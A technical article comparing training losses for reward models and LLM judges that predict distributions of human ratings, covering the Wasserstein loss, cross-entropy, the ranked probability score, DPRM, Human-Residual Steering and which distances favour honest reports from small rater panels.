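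In one experiment, Bellemare and colleagues trained neural networks to predict a distribution over the year in which a song was written, from 1922 to 2011. The network trained with the Wasserstein loss against individual songs did significantly worse on test songs than one trained with the Cramér distance, which also takes the order of the years into account and which forecasters call the ranked probability score. It did worse even when both networks were scored by the Wasserstein loss.

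The wrong optimum cannot explain that last result, since certainty about the median is the best report on that measure. One plausible reason is that the loss is hard to minimize. In a softmax model, the gradient for each raw score is qᵢ times the difference between that rating's cost and the average cost of the report. When the model is almost certain of one rating, this gradient is close to zero for every rating, even if the model is certain of the wrong one. The cross-entropy gradient, qᵢ minus the observed share, stays large when the model is almost certain of the wrong rating.

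### Adding cross-entropy: the number token loss

Developers often combine a Wasserstein loss with cross-entropy. Bellemare and colleagues mention two earlier groups that needed this combination to get good results, and suspect that the Wasserstein loss's bias was why they needed it.

In *Regress, Don’t Guess*, Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024) address the same problem as DPRM in language models that write numbers. Cross-entropy ignores how far a wrong answer is from the correct one, so if the correct digit is 2, it treats a 3 and a 9 as equally wrong. They therefore add a *number token loss* to cross-entropy, with a weight λ that is 0.3 by default. In its main version, this loss is the Wasserstein distance between the predicted digit probabilities and the correct digit. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) restates it as the expected absolute deviation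 from the correct number.

Suppose a developer trained a judge in this way on individual human ratings. The expected loss would be

−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ + λ Σ qᵢcᵢ.

To find the best report, add a multiplier μ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative for each rating to zero. This gives −pᵢ/qᵢ + λcᵢ + μ = 0, so

qᵢ = pᵢ / (μ + λcᵢ),

with μ chosen to make the total one. The formula applies when every rating has at least some support, and the best report is then unique because the logarithmic term is strictly convex. Ratings far from most people's opinions lose probability, and central ratings gain it. For the running example, the formula gives the following reports.

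| Weight λ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

At the default weight, the distortion is small, with a divergence from the truth of about 0.003, a tenth of what the majority-label term produced at α = 0.8. At λ = 2, the largest weight that Zausinger and colleagues tried, the reported share of people who would give a 1 is half the true share. Transport distances also grow with the length of the scale, so the same weight distorts ratings from 1 to 10 more than ratings from 1 to 5.

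None of this is a problem in arithmetic, for which Zausinger and colleagues mainly designed the loss, because each question has only one correct answer. The median is then that answer, and the best report is honest at any weight. The loss raised a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 13.5% to 17.7%. In a multiplication task, it also made the predicted distributions more sharply centered on the correct digit.

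Zausinger and colleagues criticize a rival method that spreads each label over nearby numbers, arguing that "there is no real uncertainty in the label". That objection is fair for multiplication, but human ratings vary, so a sharper peak could mean a less honest report. In their test closest to human ratings, a small model predicted how funny jokes were. The typical error (root mean squared error) fell from 2.01 with cross-entropy alone to 1.81 with the added term, about the same as the 1.82 from a model built to output a single number. The added term improved the point predictions, but this test could not show whether the probabilities matched any division of opinion.

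### When the target is a whole distribution

DPRM's targets are distributions over the six categories, so the result for single ratings does not apply directly. On the five-point scale, the Wasserstein distance from q to p is the sum of the absolute differences between their cumulative probabilities at the four cut points. It is zero only if every cumulative probability matches, which means q = p.

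The same distance can therefore reward an honest report when the target is the full distribution, but a certain one when the target is a single person's rating. In the running example, the honest report is at distance zero from p, but its average distance from the rating of a randomly chosen person is 1.875. Cross-entropy does not have this problem, because it is linear in its target. When the target is a histogram of ratings from a few people, the Wasserstein distance still has some of the bias toward certainty.

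DPRM has another problem that even perfect data would not fix. "Not helpful, harmless" and "helpful, harmful" both have a reward of −1, so moving probability between them adds nothing to the loss. Suppose 80% of people find a response neutral and harmless, and 20% find it not helpful but harmless. A report that puts the 20% on "helpful, harmful" has zero loss, just like the honest report, even though nobody considers the response harmful.

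The honest report is therefore one of many best reports whenever anybody chooses either category. The loss doesn't determine how the model divides the probability between them, so the division may depend on the model's starting point and on what it learned from other responses. Li and colleagues care about this kind of error, since they modify ordinary label smoothing partly to avoid marking harmless responses as harmful.

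The tie seems to be an accident of the reward table. Li and colleagues also list separate scores for each judgment: 1, 0.5 and −1 for the three levels of helpfulness, 0 for harmless and −3 for harmful. Adding these would give the three harmful categories rewards of −2, −2.5 and −4, and no two categories would tie. The rewards they actually use match a score of −2 for harmful. They could also have kept these rewards and changed the transport costs, since optimal transport allows any cost for moving between two categories. Adding an extra cost for moving from harmless to harmful would make the honest report the only best one.

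The tie doesn't harm reinforcement learning, because both categories contribute the same amount to the expected reward. It matters only if someone reads the distribution as a description of what people think.

### What DPRM's experiments measured

Li and colleagues had no large dataset of real people's judgments, so they simulated one with a commercial language model. They took 12,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which a person had chosen one response from each pair. For each response, they asked the language model to estimate how a diverse group of people would divide among the six categories. They then asked it to judge the response as several characters, including a strict scientist, an impulsive teenager and an eccentric artist, and averaged these votes into the estimate. This produced 24,000 distributions for training.

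Some of the simulation's results were built into its prompts. When the language model estimated opinions of a rejected response, the prompt included its estimate for the chosen response and an instruction to expect the rejected one to be worse. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated distributions are biased and suggest collecting real human data instead.

Li and colleagues trained versions of DPRM with cross-entropy, the Wasserstein loss and the optimal transport loss, and used each to fine-tune language models. They compared these models with one fine-tuned using a conventional single-score reward model and one with no reinforcement learning. In the test below, judges saw five responses to the same prompt, one from each version of Llama 2 7B, and chose the best. The prompts came from a dataset not used in training. The last column averages the results for seven simulated judges.

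| Reward model used in training | Chosen by people | Chosen by simulated judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 14.5% |
| Conventional, single score | 17.0% | 20.7% |
| DPRM, cross-entropy | 17.8% | 16.7% |
| DPRM, Wasserstein | 21.9% | 19.0% |
| DPRM, optimal transport | 29.7% | 29.1% |

The optimal transport version won by a clear margin with both human and simulated judges. The human result is more informative because the simulated judges were largely the same characters that had helped produce the training data. Li and colleagues do not report the number of human judges or a margin of error. The percentages are also shares of a five-way choice, in which similar responses split the vote, so they do not show how often one version would beat another head to head.

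Predicting a distribution did not help much by itself. With cross-entropy, DPRM beat the conventional reward model by less than one percentage point with human judges and trailed it with six of the seven simulated judges.

These win rates measure the quality of the fine-tuned language model's responses, not the accuracy of the reward model's distributions, which affect the language model only through the expected reward. The expected reward is −1 if the reward model reports that everyone finds a response unhelpful but harmless. It is also −1 if the reward model reports that half of people find the response helpful and harmless and the other half find it unhelpful and harmful. Reinforcement learning would treat the two reports identically, so comparing the resulting language models could not show which report was right.

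The transport loss may have done well because it directly bounds the error in the reward, the one number that reinforcement learning uses. That is a good reason to choose it for reinforcement learning, even if the predicted distributions are inaccurate.

Li and colleagues also estimated how opinions of the fine-tuned models' responses would split. For Llama 2, the estimated share of "helpful, harmless" judgments was 37.6% with optimal transport and 36.0% with cross-entropy. These estimates came from a trained DPRM, however, so they show how favorably such a reward model rates responses from a language model trained to score well on one.

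Their theoretical results also concern the expected reward. One theorem states that a response has a higher expected reward exactly when its distribution is closer, in transport cost, to unanimous approval. Unanimous approval puts all the probability on one category, so the transport cost is linear in the reported distribution and equals one minus the expected reward. The theorem therefore restates the definition of the reward and does not show that the distribution is accurate.

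A related proposition, that the response favored by more people always gets the higher reward, holds only because "favored" is defined by the same transport distance. If 70% of people find one response helpful and harmless and 30% find it unhelpful and harmful, its expected reward is −0.2. A response that everyone finds neutral and harmless gets 0.5, although 70% of people rate it lower than the first. A developer may well want to give serious harm this much weight, but the reward then doesn't measure majority preference.

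### Tests against real opinions, and later uses of transport

A direct test would compare predicted distributions with real people's answers. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) makes this comparison with OpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the share of people who chose each answer. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on 90% of the data, using either the KL divergence or the Wasserstein distance as the loss, and kept the rest for validation. Training on the Wasserstein distance led to a higher KL divergence on the validation questions than training on the KL divergence. They attributed this to the KL divergence's sensitivity to answers with low predicted probability. They mainly used the KL divergence in their other experiments, partly because it does not require the answers to have an order.

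Survey samples are usually much larger than panels of three or five raters, so the honest report is close to the best one under both losses. The comparison mostly shows what kinds of error remain after training. A model trained on the divergence can also be expected to do better when evaluated by it.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) uses the same kind of data but trains with cross-entropy, because it is proper, and uses the Wasserstein distance only for evaluation. This combination is sensible when the reference is a large survey. Cross-entropy rewards honesty whatever the sample size, and the Wasserstein distance measures how far the misplaced probability is from where it should be.

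Later reward models have kept DPRM's idea of predicting a distribution more often than its loss. *Diffusion Reward Models* compares its sampling model with two other successors, QRM and URM, which describe the reward with a fixed family of distributions. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats the reward as a position on an ordered quality scale and learns the probability of each position from comparisons between responses.

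Optimal transport has other uses in reward modeling. *APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses it to set the margin by which a preferred response should outscore a rejected one, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to match predictions to unreliable preference data. Both reward models output a single score. The model in *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) predicts a distribution, but it describes the chance that a partial solution to a mathematics problem will lead to a correct answer, not how people would rate it.

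In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) apply transport after training. They collect a judge's scores over many responses and compute the map that turns the distribution of those scores into the distribution of human ratings. This can correct a judge that generally scores too high or too low, but it does not make the report on each response honest. Suppose people gave half of the responses a 1 and the other half a 5. A judge that gave a 5 to every response people rated 1, and a 1 to every response they rated 5, would already match the overall distribution, so the map would leave its scores unchanged.

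## The ranked probability score in a judge steered toward human ratings

When the target is one person's rating, the Wasserstein distance rewards putting all the probability on the median. Squaring the differences between cumulative probabilities in its formula removes this problem and gives the *ranked probability score* (RPS). The RPS still takes the order of the ratings into account, but only the honest report gets the best expected score.

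Lyu and colleagues use the ranked probability score (RPS) in Human-Residual Steering (HRS), a method that trains small corrections inside a judge while keeping the judge's own weights fixed. In 39 of 42 comparisons, RPS brought their judges closer to the histograms of human ratings than cross-entropy did. It is less clear that RPS did better because it takes the order of the ratings into account.

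### Four yes-or-no forecasts

A five-point scale has four cut points, one between each pair of neighboring ratings. Each cut point raises a yes-or-no question, such as whether the rater will give a 2 or lower. The report answers with its cumulative probability at that point, Qⱼ. RPS adds up the squared errors of the four answers:

RPS(q, k) = Σⱼ (Qⱼ − 1[k ≤ j])², for j = 1 to 4,

where 1[k ≤ j] is 1 if the observed rating k is j or lower, and 0 otherwise. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) writes RPS in the same way, as a sum of yes-or-no Brier scores. Some versions divide the sum by the number of cut points, which doesn't affect the best report.

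The reports (0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.45, 0.40) and (0.45, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.40) have the same cross-entropy when a rater gives a 5. Their RPS penalties are 0.395 and 1.115, because the second report puts most of its misplaced probability at the far end of the scale.

To find the best report, take one cut point at a time. A share Fⱼ of raters would give rating j or lower, so the expected squared error there is

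Fⱼ(1 − Qⱼ)² + (1 − Fⱼ)Qⱼ² = (Qⱼ − Fⱼ)² + Fⱼ(1 − Fⱼ).

The last term comes from the raters' disagreement and does not depend on the report. A report's expected score therefore exceeds the honest report's by Σ(Qⱼ − Fⱼ)², the sum of the squared gaps between reported and true cumulative probabilities. This sum is zero only if all four gaps are zero. Each rating's probability is the difference between two neighboring cumulative probabilities, so the report must then equal the true distribution, and RPS is strictly proper.

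The table applies this to the running example, p = (0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.15, 0.40). The last column gives the expected Wasserstein distance to one person's rating.

| Report | Expected RPS | Expected Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9375 | 1.875 |
| Shares of 1 and 5 swapped | 0.9775 | 1.925 |
| 20% for every rating | 1.01 | 1.81 |
| Certainty of a 4 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Certainty of a 5 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

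The two losses are equal for reports of certainty and differ for all others. A second formula for RPS, which Hilfiker and colleagues use, shows why:

RPS(q, k) = Σᵢ qᵢ|i − k| − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢqⱼ|i − j|.

The first term is the Wasserstein distance from the report to the observed rating. The second subtracts half the average distance between two ratings drawn at random from the report, which gives the report credit for being spread out. This credit is 0.9375 for the honest report, half its average distance of 1.875, and zero for a report that puts all its probability on one rating.

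Small panels don't change the best report either. Lyu and colleagues point out that averaging RPS over a response's ratings gives the squared distance between the reported and observed cumulative probabilities, plus a term that does not depend on the report. Averaged over the panels that might have rated the response, this score is lowest when the report matches the true distribution, whatever the panel size.

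### A mistaken claim about strictness

In *Deep and Interpretable Regression Models for Ordinal Outcomes*, Kook, Herzog and colleagues (2020) also treat the RPS as a sum of Brier scores to show that it is proper. They state that it is not strictly proper, because swapping individual probabilities can leave the sum unchanged.

Propriety concerns the average penalty over all the ratings that people would give. Swapping the shares of two ratings can still leave the penalty for a single observed rating unchanged. If a rater gives a 3, the reports (0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.3, 0) both have a penalty of 0.10. But if the first report is the true distribution, the second has an expected penalty 0.08 higher. In the running example, swapping the shares of 1 and 5 adds 0.01 to the expected penalty at each cut point, or 0.04 in total.

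The proof therefore shows that RPS is strictly proper and that Kook and colleagues were wrong. Hilfiker and colleagues also call it strictly proper, as does *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (Haas, Killmaier and colleagues, 2026). The mistake did not affect how Kook and colleagues trained their models, because they trained with a form of cross-entropy and used RPS only for evaluation.

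Their paper also shows that a loss can account for the order of the categories without being proper. One such loss uses quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes distant errors more heavily. When the true shares are 30%, 40% and 30%, this loss is lower for a report of 10%, 80% and 10% than for the honest one. On photographs of faces sorted into seven age groups, a network trained with the kappa loss had an average RPS of 0.101, compared with 0.052 for one trained with cross-entropy.

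### The squared earth mover's loss

Image researchers adopted the same formula under another name. In *Squared Earth Mover's Distance-based Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks*, Hou, Yu and Samaras (2016) wanted to penalize near misses less than distant ones when training networks to estimate age or judge photographs. Their loss sums the squared differences between predicted and target cumulative probabilities. When the target is a single label, its cumulative probability is 0 below the label and 1 from the label upward, so the loss is exactly RPS.

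Hou and colleagues squared the differences because this usually makes training converge faster, not because it rewards honest reports. But squaring also makes the loss proper. Without it, the loss against a single label is the ordinary Wasserstein distance, which is not proper.

The squaring has to apply to the gap at each cut point. Squaring the distances between ratings, as in the previous section, leaves the loss improper. Hou and colleagues also tried squaring the reported probabilities, in a term they added to cross-entropy. The simplest version multiplies each squared probability by the distance from that rating to the observed one. If a developer used this version alone, the best report in the running example would be about (0.16, 0.19, 0.22, 0.23, 0.20), which hides the division almost completely.

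They had added that term because training with the unsquared loss worked badly. The judge's predictions drifted toward equal probabilities for every label, so training did not reach even that loss's optimum, which is itself not an honest distribution.

In *NIMA*, Talebi and Milanfar (2017) used the loss to predict how people would rate photographs. Their main dataset, AVA, contains about 255,000 photographs, each rated from 1 to 10 by an average of 200 people. They describe their loss as the squared one, but their formula takes the square root of the average squared gap. *KonIQ-10k* (2019) describes the image-quality loss in the same way.

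The square root changes the best report when the target is a single rating, but not when the target is the whole distribution, because then the loss is still zero only for an exact match. With single ratings, the average squared distance to a set of points is lowest at their mean, which here is the true distribution, whereas the average unsquared distance is lowest at a kind of median. In the running example, the best report under the rooted loss is about (0.175, 0.07, 0.045, 0.185, 0.525), which makes the most common rating look like a majority view.

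With 200 raters per photograph, the effect should be small. Two other datasets that Talebi and Milanfar used provide only the mean and standard deviation of the ratings. The researchers filled in the rest of each distribution by maximizing its entropy, so on those datasets the network learned an assumed shape rather than the actual distribution of ratings.

### Weighting the cut points

A developer may care more about some mistakes, such as confusing a 1 with a 2 on a safety scale, than about others. RPS can account for this by giving each cut point a weight wⱼ. The expected excess then becomes Σwⱼ(Qⱼ − Fⱼ)². If every weight is positive, this is still zero only for the honest report.

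With a weight of zero, the score is still proper but no longer strictly proper. If the cut between 2 and 3 has no weight, moving probability between those ratings doesn't change the score. The report (0.30, 0, 0.15, 0.15, 0.40) then scores the same as the honest one. Hilfiker and colleagues find the same problem in a score for networks that, in one limit, doesn't depend on how a report divides probability within a connected group.

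The tie between two of DPRM's categories is of this kind. Squaring the cumulative gaps would make DPRM's loss proper for individual judgments but would not separate the two categories.

*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) describes RPS as suited to outcomes that people can rank but whose differences they cannot quantify. This is true of the report with the best expected score, which is the same whatever the distances between outcomes. But the size of the penalty for a wrong report depends on those distances, since equal weights treat every step on the scale as the same size.

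### Correcting a judge from the inside

An HRS judge receives a fixed prompt that names a criterion and asks for one rating. Its report comes from the probabilities of the rating tokens, as in the judge of Chen and colleagues. HRS changes the hidden state, which is the list of numbers that represents the prompt at one layer of the model, and leaves the judge's weights unchanged.

HRS learns a small set of directions, usually eight, in which to move the hidden state. For each response, a linear function of the original hidden state and the judge's original rating scores determines how far to move in each direction. The remaining layers then process the corrected hidden state as usual and produce a new report. HRS needs human ratings only for training. It trains at most 115,000 parameters in a judge with about seven billion.

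Lyu and colleagues first tested whether such corrections could work by calculating them from the human ratings of the test items. They measured the results by *Jensen–Shannon distance*, the square root of the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. It ranges from 0 to about 0.83. For one judge, Qwen2.5-7B, the corrections reduced the average distance from 0.565 to 0.179. Limiting them to eight directions kept about 84% of the improvement.

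This was a fairly easy test, because the corrections used the answers and each report contained only three to six probabilities. The calculated directions did not prove essential. On the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2, training from random directions gave a distance of 0.429, compared with 0.433 from the calculated ones.

For ordinal ratings, training minimizes the ranked probability score, averaged over each response's raters. A small added penalty discourages large corrections and so slightly favors the judge's original report. For unordered labels, such as whether one sentence contradicts another, cumulative probabilities are meaningless, so Lyu and colleagues use cross-entropy instead.

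HRS was tested on eleven ordinal benchmarks, most with three raters per item, and three benchmarks with unordered labels. Across all fourteen, HRS reduced the average distance for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.565 to 0.352. Dirichlet calibration, the best method that adjusted only the judge's output probabilities, reached 0.377. HRS also had a lower proper score than every such method on 12 of the 14 benchmarks, measured by RPS for ordinal ratings and the Brier score for the rest.

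### RPS against cross-entropy

Lyu and colleagues tested the choice of loss by retraining HRS on the ordinal benchmarks with cross-entropy instead of RPS. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon distance for each judge.

| Judge | Trained with RPS | Trained with cross-entropy | Benchmarks on which RPS was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.370 | 0.389 | 11 of 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.385 | 0.403 | 10 of 11 |
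| Gemma 2 9B | 0.367 | 0.387 | 10 of 11 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.341 | 0.357 | 8 of 9 |

RPS was better in 39 of the 42 comparisons, and 30 of these differences were statistically significant. Cross-entropy was significantly better in two comparisons, for Gemma on the consistency of news summaries and for Llama on preferences between pieces of code. The 42 comparisons are not independent, because the judges share datasets and several benchmarks rate the same texts on different criteria.

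The advantage nearly disappears when performance is measured by RPS itself against individual ratings. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average RPS was about 0.454 after training with RPS and 0.456 after training with cross-entropy. RPS training was better on eight benchmarks and worse on three. Only four of the differences were significant, two in each direction.

The ranked probability score, computed on individual ratings, is lowest on average for the honest report, so this result deserves at least as much weight as the distances. It is a separate question whether Jensen–Shannon distance is fair to honest reports when the histogram contains only three ratings. Much of the 0.454 comes from disagreement that no report can remove, so the difference of 0.002 may be a larger share of the avoidable error than it appears.

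### Did the order of the ratings make the difference?

Lyu and colleagues take the distance results as support for using the order of the ratings in training. They recommend RPS as the default for matching distributions of ordinal ratings, but don't claim it is better on every measure. However, the setups they compared may have differed in more than the loss.

The only cross-entropy Lyu and colleagues define has a smoothed histogram as its target, made by moving each response's histogram part of the way toward the average shares in the training data. RPS uses the individual ratings unchanged. Their appendix explains how they chose the smoothing strength for ordinal ratings, but this does not prove that the cross-entropy version used smoothed histograms, because the calculated corrections needed them too. It probably did, but Lyu and colleagues never say so directly, only that the architecture,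 data and validation procedure were the same.

If the targets were smoothed, the best report under RPS was the true distribution, while the best report under cross-entropy was a mixture of the true distribution and the dataset's average. In that case, the experiment can't separate the effect of order from the effect of smoothing.

Lyu and colleagues also tested three benchmarks with unordered labels, replacing cross-entropy against the smoothed histogram with the Brier score on individual labels. The Jensen–Shannon distance fell from 0.292 to 0.267 on DynaSent and by 0.004 on each of the other two, but the Brier score on test labels improved only on DynaSent. As in the ordinal result, the distance improved more clearly than the proper score, even though these labels have no order to exploit.

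Both changes replaced a logarithmic penalty with a squared one, and probably also replaced smoothed targets with unaltered ratings. Either replacement could account for some of the gain. The evidence from the unordered labels is weak, since it comes from single runs and two of the three improvements are very small. A clean test would train models with each loss on the same unsmoothed ratings.

### A fine-tuned judge with an improper loss did better

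Lyu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with their own implementation of Chen and colleagues' method. The method's loss includes a term for the majority label and an adversary, so the report that minimizes it is generally not honest. The fine-tuned model still reached an average Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.338, compared with 0.352 for HRS, and was better on 13 of the 14 benchmarks, all except the consistency of summaries.

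The measure of distance doesn't explain this result. In the one run where Lyu and colleagues compare the methods on several measures, the fine-tuned judge also had the better proper score on 13 benchmarks. In ChaosNLI, 100 people labeled each test item, so the histogram is close to the true distribution. The fine-tuned judge's distance there was 0.184, compared with 0.198 for HRS.

The result is weak evidence about the losses themselves, because fine-tuning changed 10.1 million parameters, about 88 times as many as HRS. But it shows that a flexible model trained with a loss whose optimum is slightly wrong can come closer to the truth than a constrained model trained with a loss whose optimum is right. Fine-tuning the same model with RPS would show whether the bias in Chen and colleagues' loss still makes its predictions worse.

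### Where HRS lost

HRS had a lower Jensen–Shannon distance than Dirichlet calibration on 12 of the 14 benchmarks, but a higher KL divergence on 8. One likely reason for the higher KL divergence is that Dirichlet calibration trains on the log score, which heavily penalizes very small probabilities, while RPS barely penalizes them. In the running example, the report (0.30, 0.10, 0, 0.20, 0.40) assigns zero probability to a rating of 3. Its expected RPS is only 0.0025 above the honest report's, but its KL divergence from the truth is infinite.

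On the ordinal benchmarks, HRS also had a higher calibration error than the competing method SAJA in 8 of 11 comparisons. This error is measured by comparing the judge's probabilities with a single aggregated label for each item, so it is a poor test of honesty about disagreement. In the running example, a large panel's most common rating would almost always be 5, so an honest report of 40% for that rating would look badly underconfident.

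The trained methods, including HRS and fine-tuning, also worsened many reports that were already good. On the quarter of HelpSteer2 items where the untrained judge had the lowest RPS, Lyu and colleagues found that these methods made between 71% and 84% of reports worse. Honest training should produce some of this worsening. A judge that is certain of a 5 gets a perfect score when all three raters happen to give a 5, and any report that allows for disagreement must then score worse. The rest may be real damage, but three ratings per item are too few to tell the two apart.

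The corrections were still useful for estimating opinion across a whole dataset. In a simulation on two benchmarks, Lyu and colleagues combined the judge's probabilities with human ratings for about 10% of the items. With HRS, the estimates were as precise as estimates from 38% to 39% more human-rated items without a judge. The original judge's probabilities were equivalent to only 2% more human-rated items on one benchmark and reduced precision on the other.

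The corrections transferred poorly between tasks. On seven benchmarks with five-point scales, the average ranked probability score was 0.473 when HRS trained on the same benchmark and 0.850 when it trained on a different one, compared with 1.096 for the original judge. Dirichlet calibration transferred better, with an average of 0.732. A developer who changes the task should therefore collect new ratings.

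## Comparing reports with histograms from a few raters

Researchers usually test a distributional reward model by measuring how far its reports are from histograms of human ratings. Many datasets have only three to five raters per item, so even an honest report will rarely match the histogram exactly. The distance should still be smallest on average for the honest report, but several popular distances, including Wasserstein and Jensen–Shannon, do not meet this requirement.

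Climate scientists have the same problem when they compare a simulated climate with a short weather record. In *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013) asked which distances favor the right model when the record is short. Their case study compared fifteen climate models on the highest temperature of each year from 1961 to 1990 in 154 areas of Europe, so each area had only thirty observations. Rating datasets often have only three ratings per item.

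### Which distances favor the honest report

Suppose n raters, drawn at random from the population, produce the histogram h. A distance d is *n-proper* if, for every true distribution p and every report q,

E d(p, h) ≤ E d(q, h),

where E is the average over all the panels of n people that might have rated the response. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues use the letter k and the word "divergence", because these measures need not be symmetric. With one rater, the condition is the ordinary definition of a proper scoring rule.

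Any proper scoring rule S yields a distance that passes this test for every n. Let S(q, h) be the average penalty on report q over the panel's ratings. The *score divergence* is

d(q, h) = S(q, h) − S(h, h).

The second term is the penalty the histogram would receive if it were the report, so a report that matches the histogram exactly has a divergence of zero. Cross-entropy gives the KL divergence, the Brier score gives the sum of squared differences between shares, and the ranked probability score gives the sum of squared differences between cumulative probabilities.

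The proof is short. The average penalty is h₁S(q, 1) + … + h₅S(q, 5), which is linear in the histogram, and each observed share hₖ equals the true share pₖ on average. The expected divergence is therefore

E d(q, h) = S(q, p) − E S(h, h).

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is lowest at q = p because S is proper. If S is strictly proper, no other report does as well. The raters don't need to be independent of each other, as long as each is a random draw from the same population.

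The panel size affects only the second term, which is the same for every report. In the running example, p = (0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.15, 0.40). With one rater, the expected Brier divergence is 0.715 for the honest report and 1.20 for a report that is certain of a 5. With three raters, it is 0.238 and 0.723. The difference is 0.485 in both cases, which equals the second report's divergence from p. The difference in score divergence between two judges is therefore an unbiased estimate of the true gap between them, for any panel size.

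Cross-entropy gives the KL divergence KL(h‖q), with the histogram h first. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues print the formula with the report q first, but their proof does not cover that reversed form, which is unsuitable for small panels.

### The distances that fail

Thorarinsdottir and colleagues found that three widely used distances are not n-proper in general.

The Wasserstein distance can score a false forecast better than the true distribution. In their example, the true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. Its expected distance from a single observation is 1/3, while a forecast that is certain of 0.5 has an expected distance of 1/4. In simulations with up to 25 observations, a forecast concentrated on a few evenly spaced points still scored better than the true distribution. They conclude that this distance encourages simulations with too little variation.

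The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, fails on the same example. With one observation, reporting the truth gives an expected distance of 3/4, while a forecast split equally between 0 and 1 gives 1/2. Similar forecasts score better than the truth with up to five observations.

The third is the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the shares. If 25% of people would say yes, a report of 10% beats the honest one in simulations with 1, 2, 5, 6 or 10 observations. With three observations, the honest report beats 10% but still loses to a report of one third, which has an expected distance of 0.225, compared with 0.235 for the honest report.

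All three distances are *asymptotically proper*, meaning that the honest report is best in the limit of large samples. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues advise against relying on this, since it is hard to know whether a given sample is large enough. They criticize only the use of these distances to rank models. A distance that is unsuitable for ranking may still be good for testing whether two samples come from the same distribution.

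### The Wasserstein distance with three raters

When the target is a single rating, the Wasserstein distance rewards putting all probability on the median rating. Using a histogram from a few raters makes the rewarded report less extreme, but it still doesn't match the true distribution of ratings.

The distance from report q to histogram h is the sum of |Qⱼ − Hⱼ| over the four cut points, where Qⱼ and Hⱼ are the reported and observed cumulative probabilities. If three people rate the response, Hⱼ can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The number of raters at or below the cut has a binomial distribution with three trials, where Fⱼ is the probability that any one rater is at or below it. Setting each Qⱼ to the median of Hⱼ minimizes the expected distance, because the median minimizes expected absolute difference.

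At the first cut, 30% of people would give a 1. The chance that none of the three raters does so is 0.343, and the chance that at most one does is 0.784, so the median share is 1/3. The same calculation gives 1/3 at the second and third cuts, where the true cumulative shares are 0.40 and 0.45, and 2/3 at the fourth, where the true cumulative share is 0.60. The best report is therefore (1/3, 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3).

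This report has an expected distance of 0.844 from the histogram, compared with 0.912 for the honest report. It more than doubles the share of people who would give a 4 and sets the shares for 2 and 3 to zero. The table shows how the best report changes as more people rate the response.

| Raters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Distance from p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.55 |
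| 3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0 |

With 20 raters, the best report is honest because a panel of 20 can reproduce p exactly, and the median of a binomial count equals its mean when the mean is a whole number. With 21 raters the error rises to 0.07, so it does not fall steadily as raters are added, but its upper bound falls in proportion to 1/n. The median of a binomial count is never more than about 0.69 from its mean, so the best cumulative probability to report at each cut is within about 0.69/n of the true one, which is less than one percentage point with 100 raters.

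Bellemare and colleagues used the same argument about medians to prove their theorem on the Wasserstein loss. With six raters and a true share of 60%, the best report is 67%. With five raters and a true share of 90%, it is 100%, because all five raters say yes 59% of the time. Bellemare and colleagues write that the median and the mean can differ by as much as 1/(2n), but the gap can be slightly larger. With five raters, 1/(2n) is 10 percentage points, but a true share of 88% also leads to a report of 100%, a gap of 12 points.

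### Training on small histograms

Training on the Wasserstein distance causes a second problem, which shrinks more slowly as raters are added. In the yes-or-no case, the slope of the true loss is always +1 or −1, so it pushes the report toward the right answer equally hard from any distance. The average slope against the histogram is 2P(H < r) − 1, where P(H < r) is the chance that the observed share H is below the report r. Near the truth, that chance is close to one half, so the slope is weak. Bellemare and colleagues show that, with n raters from an evenly divided population, the slope is substantially wrong within about 1/√n of the truth. With a hundred raters, that distance is a tenth of the scale, even though the best report is almost exactly right.

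They also prove that, for a fixed report, the gradient converges to the correct one as the panel grows, under mild conditions. This is compatible with their theorem that the worst-case bias never vanishes, because the report with the largest bias moves closer to the truth as the panel grows.

Bellemare and colleagues ran a small experiment with the outcomes 0, 1 and 10. Their model had to give 1 and 10 equal probability, so it could not match the true distribution. They trained it on the Wasserstein distance to small samples, then measured its Wasserstein distance to the full distribution. When each sample was a single observation, the trained model ended up further from the full distribution than the model with the lowest KL divergence, even though KL divergence ignores how far apart the outcomes are.

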